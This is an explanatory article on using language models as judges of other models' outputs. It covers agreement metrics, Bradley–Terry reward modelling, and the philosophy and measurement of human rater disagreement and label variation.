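# Whose preferences count when language models judge: disagreement and pluralism in AI evaluation

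## How language models became judges

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible text in reply to whatever it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM judge is a language model that people prompt or train to score or compare the outputs of other language models. Researchers use LLM judges to rank competing systems, companies use them to check their products, and developers use their verdicts to train models. People used to do this work, and they often disagree about which of two answers is better, sometimes because they are careless and sometimes because their tastes, cultures or values differ. When they disagree, a single verdict from an LLM judge will match some people's judgments and contradict others.

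### Answers without a key

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam or run generated code against a set of tests. For years researchers built most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions used to compare models) from tasks like these, because marking them cost almost nothing. Much of what people want from a chatbot can't be marked this way. One task in MT-Bench, a set of questions from 2023, is to write an "engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii". There is no list of correct posts to check the answer against, since two excellent posts may not share a sentence.

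Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. They are of little use for open-ended writing, since a good post about volcanoes may share few words with a good post about surfing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that exam-style benchmarks also miss much of what users notice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, scored 47 out of 100, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on chat transcripts, scored 52. On the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, they scored 2.6 and 6.4 out of ten. The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to mark the MT-Bench answers because they considered human evaluation too slow and costly to run at scale.

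### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a team wants to know whether the new version of its chatbot writes better than the old one. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The team gathers its cases, here a set of questions with both versions' answers, and chooses the criteria, which are called a rubric when written as a list. The team then tries several prompt wordings and judge models and settles on one combination. The judge scores every case, and the team adds up the results. Finally, the team checks the judge itself, typically by comparing it with a reference. The reference is often a set of ratings from a particular group of people, called the human panel.

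The default prompt that Zheng and colleagues published for pairwise comparison is written in ordinary English. It gives the model a user's question and two answers, and tells it to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must write a short explanation, then end with a code for "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". Because the order of the answers can affect the verdict, the team ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. Swapping does not correct a judge's bias towards longer or more neatly formatted answers.

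A judge can also grade one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 10. With many systems to rank, this requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair, since ten chatbots make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. But single grades can fail to reflect small differences, and they may shift when the judge model changes. For questions with a right answer, the prompt can include a reference solution. GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials on maths problems under the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand.

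A judge model's written verdict hides the probabilities behind it. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. At the point where the verdict goes, it might assign 0.7 to "A" and 0.3 to "B". Most set-ups keep only the most likely option. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, instead averaged over the options, weighted by their probabilities. In 92 of 120 comparisons, across four judge models and two test sets, the average was more accurate than the most likely option at identifying the answer people preferred. The discarded probabilities therefore contain some information about quality, but this result does not show whether they also contain information about how much people disagree.

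### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from the study by Zheng and colleagues, as does the figure people most often quote in its favour. The team set up two sources of human judgments, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put any question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply before learning which chatbot wrote it. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month.

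The team defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, each of a different kind, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters on MT-Bench 85% of the time, and the human voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%. Two judges voting at random would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them.

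The finding of "over 80% agreement, the same as between humans" was enough to launch the use of language models as judges. GPT-4 has since had many successors, and later work has raised doubts about what such a percentage shows.

### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards adopted LLM judges early. Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, and the platform's paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), announced the release of 100,000 votes. But votes take time to collect, and developers may want results quickly. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, an automatic substitute that uses 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the resulting ranking matched the human one more closely than other common automatic benchmarks did.

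Companies also use judges to decide whether a product is fit to release and which of its answers need a second look. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 who reported how they evaluate a deployed agent, 52% used LLM judges and 74% used human checks. The figures were 53.3% and 59.8% in *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents. Pan and colleagues also interviewed teams, and every team that used a judge also used human review. One team makes software that helps clinicians get insurers' approval, and its judge gives each response a confidence score. An expert reviews the low-scoring responses, and staff inspect a random share of the high-scoring ones.

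The remaining use of a judge's verdicts is in training, where they change the next model's behaviour instead of just describing the current one's. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jury Duty* that any bias in the judge can pass into the models that learn from it.

The use of LLM judges has spread very fast. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four leading conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of that year's papers checked the LLM judge against human judgements. Adoption in medicine started later but grew faster. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 7 studies in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. By July 2026, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual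 Settings* (2026) described LLM judges as the dominant way of evaluating many kinds of generated text, though mostly in English.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Training on preferences usually uses a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences to give an answer a numerical score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic recipe, which starts with a language model that can follow a user's questions. Developers collect comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer, and train the reward model on these. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A pairwise judge reads both answers together, whereas a reward model scores each separately and, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, the answer with the higher score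 wins.

The people in this recipe supply only choices, and the model has to produce scores. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write rA and rB for the scores of answers A and B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A is one point ahead, the probability is 73%, and if A is three points ahead, it is 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

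To train the reward model, developers use the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. For each comparison, they compute the probability that the current scores give to the answer the person chose, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.69 for a choice the model rated at 50% and 3.0 for one it rated at 5%. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons, often many thousands of them, so that the scores come to fit the recorded choices as well as a single set of scores can.

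The same formula ranks whole chatbots. Chatbot Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, and later changed to a version of Bradley–Terry. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a plain average of win rates would ignore how strong each chatbot's opponents were. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, beating a strong opponent raises a chatbot's score more than beating a weak one.

The distinction between judges and reward models has blurred. Lambert classifies LLM judges as "generative" reward models because developers can feed a judge's verdict straight into training. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which one language model writes a rubric for each prompt, a second determines which items an answer satisfies, and the result becomes the reward. Training repeats this many times, so even a small systematic bias in the scoring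 can grow.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers use one of a few measures to compare a language model judge with people. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict.

Correlation suits scores better than verdicts. It measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that they move in perfect step, 0 that they show no such pattern, and −1 that one rises as the other falls. Correlation ignores how high or low the scores are overall, so a judge that gives every essay exactly two points more than a teacher does has a correlation of 1 with the teacher, even though the two never give the same mark.

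Raw agreement has a weakness of its own, which is that raters often agree by luck. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's warning that a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are good anyway. Take 100 answers of which human experts accept 95, and a judge that accepts everything. Raw agreement is 95%, and the judge has caught none of the faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

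kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their overall proportion of each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. For the lenient judge that is also 95%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The correction can be large. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had several people answer the same yes-or-no questions about research papers, and found 81% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.51.

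Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, as with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lee and colleagues apply the customary thresholds of 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Researchers conventionally treat a low alpha as a sign of unreliable data, which makes sense if the raters were trying to find the same right answer.

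### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. Most datasets keep only a pooled label, a single rating that combines several people's ratings by majority, mean or median. Here the pooled label is "A", as it would be if all 100 people had chosen A.

People often disagree in real data. In the MT-Bench votes that Wang and colleagues used, people were unanimous on 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons. The team measured its judges' accuracy on those and left out the other 682.

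What a reward model learns from the example depends on whether developers train it on the 100 separate votes or on the pooled label. With separate votes, the penalty is smallest when A's score is about 0.41 points above B's, and the formula then returns exactly 60%. With the pooled label, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap widens, and only the rest of the data and the limits of training stop the model from predicting that A is certain to win. Even the 60% is ambiguous, because it fits 60 people who are sure of A and 40 who are sure of B as well as it fits 100 unsure people who would each pick A six times out of ten.

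If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, a judge that picks A matches the majority label but contradicts 40 people. A judge that calls a tie may match nobody, since all 100 had a preference. It could report that 60 per cent prefer A, which is accurate for this panel, but another hundred people might split differently, and a developer who must ship one of the two answers still has to choose. The judge could also recommend A to some readers and B to others, but only if it had some idea of why the 40 chose B, which the vote count doesn't show.

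## Error, ambiguity and reasonable disagreement

When 40 out of 100 people prefer the less popular answer, some may have misread it, some may have interpreted the question differently, and some may want something else from an answer. Four sources of disagreement in ratings are worth distinguishing: mistakes, ambiguous questions, differing tastes, and differing values or norms.

A slip is a rating the rater would take back after a second look. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four people to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to write down why. In one pair, the first sentence was about how little effort the Jesuits in Asia had made to convert local people, and according to the second, they had helped to convert them. One rater marked the second as following from the first because "the speaker does not understand".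 Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the reason probably belonged to another pair. At least a month later, all four raters looked again and rejected the reason, including the one who had written it.

People who otherwise agree can disagree about which answer is better when a question is ambiguous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs of chatbot answers on which raters had disagreed. One user had typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), and could have meant either of the two answers the raters compared. In one, the chatbot introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it imitates a database's command line and waits for instructions.

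When raters disagree because of taste, they agree on what the user wanted but prefer different responses. Another user in the same collection asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and raters disagreed about which of two poems was better.

Disagreements about values and norms are about what answers anyone should get. A third user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects physical discipline, and the second offers some methods. Someone who thinks it wrong to hit animals may object to anybody getting the second answer, whereas someone who likes the first bean poem loses nothing if a stranger gets the other one.

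Rechecking judgments corrects careless mistakes, a clearer prompt removes much of the ambiguity, and a chatbot can give different users the style they like, but none of these remedies settles a conflict of values.

### Unwanted variation

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%. These errors don't cancel out, because the company loses customers when a price is too high and money when it is too low.

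Bias is the average error, and noise is how much judgments vary around their own average. If the right price is 10 and two underwriters set 8 and 14, their average is 11, so the bias is 1. Each price is 3 away from that average, so the noise is 3. The mean squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, which equals bias squared plus noise squared, 1 + 9.

Kahneman and his co-authors then divide noise into three parts. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others on average. Stable pattern noise arises because each judge has lasting, individual reactions to particular cases. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times, perhaps because of mood or tiredness.

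The word "unwanted" in their definition excludes matters of taste and opinion, where nobody minds if differences remain. A rater who always marks down long answers to simple questions adds stable pattern noise if the panel is supposed to estimate one common measure of quality. If the panel is there to record what different people like, that habit is part of what the researchers wanted to find out, even though the scores are identical.

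For chatbot ratings, a narrower definition of noise avoids this problem. Noise is then variation that the raters themselves would correct on careful reflection, whereas reasonable disagreement persists among informed, careful and sincere people.

### Can both sides be right?

The best-known account of why such disagreement persists is the political philosopher John Rawls's list of the "burdens of judgment" in *Political Liberalism* (1993). The evidence on a hard question can be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague in borderline cases, so people must interpret them. People's different experiences of life shape how they assess evidence and values. Often there are different kinds of moral consideration on both sides, and no society has room for every value, so it has to choose among them. Two doctors who compare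 a blunt answer about a prognosis with a gentle one could disagree for several of these reasons without either being careless.

Rawls was writing about religion, morality and politics. He explained how people can reach different conclusions without being stupid, selfish or inattentive, even if one of them is mistaken.

The philosopher Max Kölbel discussed a stronger idea in "Faultless Disagreement" (2004). A disagreement is faultless if one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. It is hard to see how this is possible. Suppose Ana judges that the first bean poem is better than the second, and Ben judges that it isn't. If the first poem is better, Ben believes something false, and if it isn't, Ana does. Believing something false seems to be a mistake, so one of them seems to be at fault.

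One solution is to treat Ana's claim as being about Ana ("better by my taste") and Ben's as being about Ben. Both claims can then be true, but Ana and Ben no longer disagree. Kölbel instead makes truth relative to a perspective in matters like these. Ana and Ben dispute the same proposition, which is true from her perspective and false from his, and people are mistaken only if they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective. This fits the poems quite well but fits the question about pets less well, since people who condemn hitting animals usually think the other side is mistaken.

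David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) is the classic case for the opposing view that some judges are better than others, even in matters of taste. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is emptied, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume thought good critics of art are like these tasters. He described them as having good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and took their joint verdict as the standard of taste. On this view, a vote of 60 to 40 means little until one knows who voted, because a rater who has read hundreds of travel blogs, for example, may notice clichés that others miss.

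The key in the barrel proved who was right, but most writing contains no such proof. Good critics are also hard to identify without already knowing which works are good. Hume accepted that even good critics would sometimes differ because of temperament and the customs of their age and country. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, for example, and Hume called such diversity "entirely blameless on both sides". Relying on Hume's best judges would therefore reduce disagreement but not end it, and it would leave open whether their ratings should outweigh other people's.

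### From gold labels to human label variation

Researchers in language technology long worked as if every item had one right answer, called the gold label. They usually got it by paying several people to label the same text and taking the majority answer. If the labellers often disagreed, researchers blamed the labellers or the instructions.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, attacked this practice with examples from medical text. They asked crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, which relation a sentence expresses between two marked terms. One sentence was about gadolinium agents and a disease that appears in patients with kidney failure who receive them. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings are reasonable. Disagreement among the workers was also a sign that a sentence was vague. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics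 the first-line treatment for typhus expressed "treats", but workers split over a sentence that only implied a link between DDT and typhus, by describing DDT's use against the insects that carry the disease when antibiotics were scarce.

Aroyo and Welty also argued that detailed instructions can produce agreement without improving the labels. Under the guidelines of one earlier project, the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" expresses that Lewinsky is located in the capital. Raters who follow that rule will agree on a label that a natural reading contradicts. Even medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences, and they tended to mark relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not express.

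Aroyo and Welty's examples support the claim that some sentences have several good readings. Other sentences, like the one about first-line treatment, have only one. The examples do not support the broader conclusion that Aroyo and Welty drew from such results, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement.

Plank (2022) gave the newer approach its usual name in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters, whether they come from ambiguity, uncertainty, real disagreement or several correct answers, but not for errors such as slips of attention. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold. Kölbel would question that suggestion, but "variation" has the practical advantage of not committing researchers to a theory of truth before they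 count the labels.

People's answers vary even in tasks that look like logic. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, describe a case in which 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves and then decided whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Of the 100, 82 said it follows, 17 said the question was open, and one saw a contradiction. The answer depends on how broadly one reads "generally" and on whether electronics counts as a typical technology.

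Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading conferences and found a "consensus trap", in which labelling practices still treat disagreement as technical noise. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) warns of the opposite mistake, in which researchers often equate all variation in labels with human label variation, although the raw labels also contain noise.

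### Ten causes of split preferences

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in the kind of data developers use to train chatbots. They used two datasets that include individual ratings as well as pooled labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four people rated each pair, choosing one answer or a tie and stating whether any preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The team treated a one-point gap between two of these scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as significant.

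They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred opposite answers, and left out pairs where every rater was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Many of these disagreements were strong. Among the pairs the team set aside for testing, 74 of 500 in MultiPref and 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2 had raters with significant preferences in opposite directions.

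To find out why, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity (length and detail) | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
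| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements stem from differences between individuals rather than rater error.

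That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The "errors" row covers faults in the chatbots' answers that some raters missed or minded less than others did, but it doesn't cover slips by the raters. The team inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and did not ask the raters for their reasons. If someone clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, a researcher would see one long answer and one short one, and would probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

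The researchers did not fully agree on the causes either. Three of them independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset. Cohen's kappa, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref, just above the customary minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, below it. The broad pattern probably holds because verbosity is so far ahead of the other causes, but small gaps between causes mean little.

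### Asking the same person again

Some inconsistency in preference data comes from people changing their own choices rather than from disagreement between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

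These figures give a baseline for disagreement between people. Two raters with identical tastes, each as changeable as these ten, would also agree on about 68% of the pairs if their changes of mind were unrelated. If members of a panel agree at least that often, changes of mind are enough to explain their disagreements, and only a lower rate needs another explanation, such as different tastes.

Few researchers collect this information. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology found 56 that reported asking the same raters again.

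A repeat test does not always separate error from indecision. Someone who has misunderstood the instructions may give the same wrong rating twice, and someone who is torn may change sides without having been careless. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) offers some support for the second point. It found that raters who disagreed with others were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, which looks more like indecision than haste. People may also remember their earlier choice or learn more about the task as they go. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that the extra work can tire raters and lower their standards, which adds noise to the test.

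An easier check is to include items with an obvious answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, and some pairs were identical. The raters gave the top score in 46 of their 48 judgments of identical pairs. Such items catch raters who aren't reading but reveal little about how carefully raters judge difficult pairs.

### Agreement within a group

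Suppose ten people compare responses A and B. All five people in one group choose A, and all five in another choose B. Only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of raters agree (44%), which makes the data look unreliable, but agreement within each group is 100%. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, so a large gap between agreement within groups and agreement overall suggests a real difference of view.

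Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, generalized this test by splitting the variation in labels into the effects of the item's difficulty, the rater's general tendencies, the rater's own reading of that item, and the occasion. The last three correspond closely to level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise in Kahneman's scheme. But Chew and colleagues allow that a rater's lasting reading of an item may be a legitimate interpretation, whereas an insurer would see only inconsistency.

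They applied the method to the second round of the *VariErr* study, in which the raters had judged one another's labels and reasons. How likely a rater was to accept a label depended about as much on the rater (a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's scale) as on the item (0.97). Some pairs of raters also accepted each other's reasons more often than their general strictness would predict (0.48). These figures are rough because there were only four raters, but the disagreements don't look like random slips.

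Stable patterns still don't prove that the disagreement is reasonable, because a group can share a mistake. Chew and colleagues point out that two raters may agree because they use the same bad shortcut or learned from the same training examples. The test can also miss real disagreement when a rater dissents alone, since it looks for consistency within a group, or when researchers choose the wrong groups. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that age, gender and education often predict ratings of hate speech poorly, while people's social media habits and their views on online toxicity predict them better.

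### Asking for reasons

In the *VariErr* study, four raters (three students of computational linguistics and one of the researchers) wrote 1,933 reasons for their labels on 500 items. After at least a month, each rater judged every reason, including their own, without seeing who had written it. They accepted 1,712 of their own reasons and rejected or doubted the other 221, about 11%.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues treated a label as an error if no one who had given it stood by a reason for it. Removing errors and withdrawn reasons raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Errors had therefore caused part of the original disagreement, but an average of 1.5 different labels per item remained. The researchers had deliberately drawn their items from a collection of divisive ones, so the proportions can't be generalized to ordinary data. The study does show that error and reasonable disagreement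 can occur together, even on the same item.

However, people are imperfect judges of their own mistakes. Of the 153 reasons for the label "neutral" that failed at least one check, writers had kept 92 that most of their colleagues had rejected. One rater, by contrast, withdrew a judgment of contradiction, although two of the other three raters accepted the reason for it. The premise was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the rater had first thought this ruled out a price of $5. The raters saw everyone's reasons before judging their own, so some may have noticed a mistake and others may have given way to the group.

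Reasons can also reveal differences between raters who gave the same rating. In about 13% of the items in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people chose the same label for different reasons. But the reason a rater gives may be convincing without being the true one. A rater who chose the longer answer out of habit can easily say afterwards that it was more thorough.

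### Disagreement as an end in itself

If some disagreement is real, researchers need a reason to keep it. The usual reason is that it is useful, since variation in labels can help a model learn which cases are hard. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank think this is not enough. The subtitle of their position paper describes a path from noise to signal to *Selbstzweck*, a German word for an end in itself.

1. Human label variation is legitimate disagreement, as distinct from error.
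2. Much of the disagreement in preference data is of this kind.
3. Such disagreement expresses the plurality of human values.
4. That plurality has value in itself, and AI systems that influence whole societies should respect it.
5. Pooling ratings into a single label erases it and replaces it with an artificial consensus.
6. Developers should therefore preserve the variation in their data for its own sake, even when doing so costs more and does not make the model more accurate.

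The first premise is a definition and provides no way to separate disagreement from error. The second rests largely on a study by Zhang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues interpret that study as showing that rater error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements, but it counted faults in answers and could not count raters' mistakes.

The third premise applies to only part of the evidence. Preferring a 53-word answer about necklaces is a matter of taste, and hardly one of values. The argument is strongest for cases like the pet question, but the most similar causes of disagreement, such as refusals, are a minority in Zhang's list. A defender could reply that small preferences reflect larger ones, such as how much a machine should lecture its users, and this may be true of some.

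The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Xu and colleagues defend mainly by pointing to the growing social influence of chatbots. Their example of good practice is a court that issues one binding majority ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. But they recommend this because it serves accountability and later legal reasoning, which makes disagreement useful rather than valuable in itself. A critic could also argue that people deserve respect, and that their disagreement matters only because they do. If everyone freely came to share a view after an open discussion, it is not obvious that anything of value would be lost. On that account, developers still have good reason not to erase people's views, but no reason to value variation for its own sake.

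Developers can keep a record of every rating and still choose a single answer to ship, as the example of the court illustrates.

### A careless rater, a false answer and a bigot

A rater may click at random to finish sooner. Xu and colleagues would say that random clicks are errors, so the argument doesn't apply to them. That is correct, but a random click for B looks the same as a considered one, and they concede that reliably separating the two is still an unsolved problem. Keeping every click also distorts the result. If 90% of attentive raters prefer A and a fifth of the panel clicks at random, A's share falls to 82%, and the minority appears to be 18% instead of 10%.

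Filtering out everyone who disagrees with the majority would remove both careless raters and dissenters. Aroyo and Welty instead flagged workers who regularly disagreed with the crowd and also did not agree with any other worker, and they report that their measures were over 90% effective at identifying poor work. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether each rater's own answers are consistent. Either method keeps a consistent minority, although the first may still exclude an attentive rater whose view nobody else on the panel shares.

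A factual error poses a different problem, because the rater may be careful and sincere. One user in HelpSteer2 asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One answer recommended Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither algorithm finds a generator by itself, yet raters disagreed about which answer was better. If the raters just believed what they read, it would be absurd to preserve both preferences as a plurality of values. The raters were uninformed, so their disagreement is not reasonable disagreement, and showing them a correct solution might well end it. A defender of preservation can still argue that the split is worth recording because it shows which mistakes people fail to notice. That justifies storing the ratings, but not training a model to satisfy them.

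The bigoted rater is the hardest of the three cases. Such a rater might consistently prefer answers that demean a minority, give the same ratings a month later, agree closely with like-minded raters and be able to explain why. Every test for noise would classify these ratings as stable disagreement. We can call the rater uninformed if the prejudice rests on false beliefs, but if it rests on contempt, facts may not change the rater's mind.

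Rawls can reply that being reasonable is partly a moral matter, and that bigots are unreasonable because they are unwilling to live with others on fair terms, as free and equal citizens. Hume could say that bigots lack freedom from prejudice, one of the marks of a good judge. But people are bad at detecting prejudice in themselves. Hume himself added a footnote to another of his essays, "Of National Characters", saying that he suspected black people of being naturally inferior to white people.

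Researchers can't identify prejudiced raters by looking for outliers. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, meaning distance from the average, from prejudice. If nine raters see nothing wrong with a remark and the tenth, who belongs to the group it insults, recognises a slur, the tenth is the statistical outlier even though the average is prejudiced. Fleisig and colleagues therefore want researchers to state in advance which differences they will accept. For a painting of a bird, "painting" and "bird" are both acceptable labels and "cat" is not. The limit is much harder to set for hate speech, and counting votes can't settle it, because the split can be nine to one whichever side is prejudiced.

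## What agreement with humans measures

Developers usually justify an LLM judge by reporting how well it agrees with humans, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench. Such figures depend on who did the rating, whether researchers compare the judge with individual raters or a pooled label, and what kind of answer raters could give. Changing any of these can turn a good result into a bad one for the same judge.

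### One judge and two panels

SummEval, which Fabbri and colleagues released in 2021, is a collection of 1,600 news summaries. Sixteen summarisation systems each summarised the same 100 articles, and two panels rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. One panel had three experts with a background in summarisation research, and the other had five crowdworkers. SummEval keeps their ratings separate, so researchers can compare the same judge with each panel.

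*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared scores from the open model Qwen2.5-32B with ratings from experts and from crowdworkers. Depending on the criterion, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Whether a team found the judge fairly good or little better than random would therefore have depended on which group it had hired.

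Carelessness among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the gap between the judge's agreement with the experts and its agreement with the crowd. People who click at random don't agree with one another, but each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The judge's ability doesn't explain the gap either. Narayanan tested six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 at the smallest size to 0.55 at the largest, while its correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07.

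SummEval noted that crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four criteria, as if they were rating its overall quality. If so, their overall scores should resemble the experts', but the correlation between the two was only 0.07. Summary length was almost unrelated to the crowdworkers' ratings, so they weren't simply rewarding long summaries.

Differences between articles accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, while differences between the 16 systems accounted for only about 1%, which is what chance would produce. For the experts, differences between systems accounted for 18% to 34%. A developer who wanted to know which system wrote the best summaries would therefore have learned almost nothing from the crowd, even though the crowd's average ratings pass the usual tests of reliability. Those tests measure whether raters are consistent with one another,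 and raters can be consistent about something other than what the developer wants to know.

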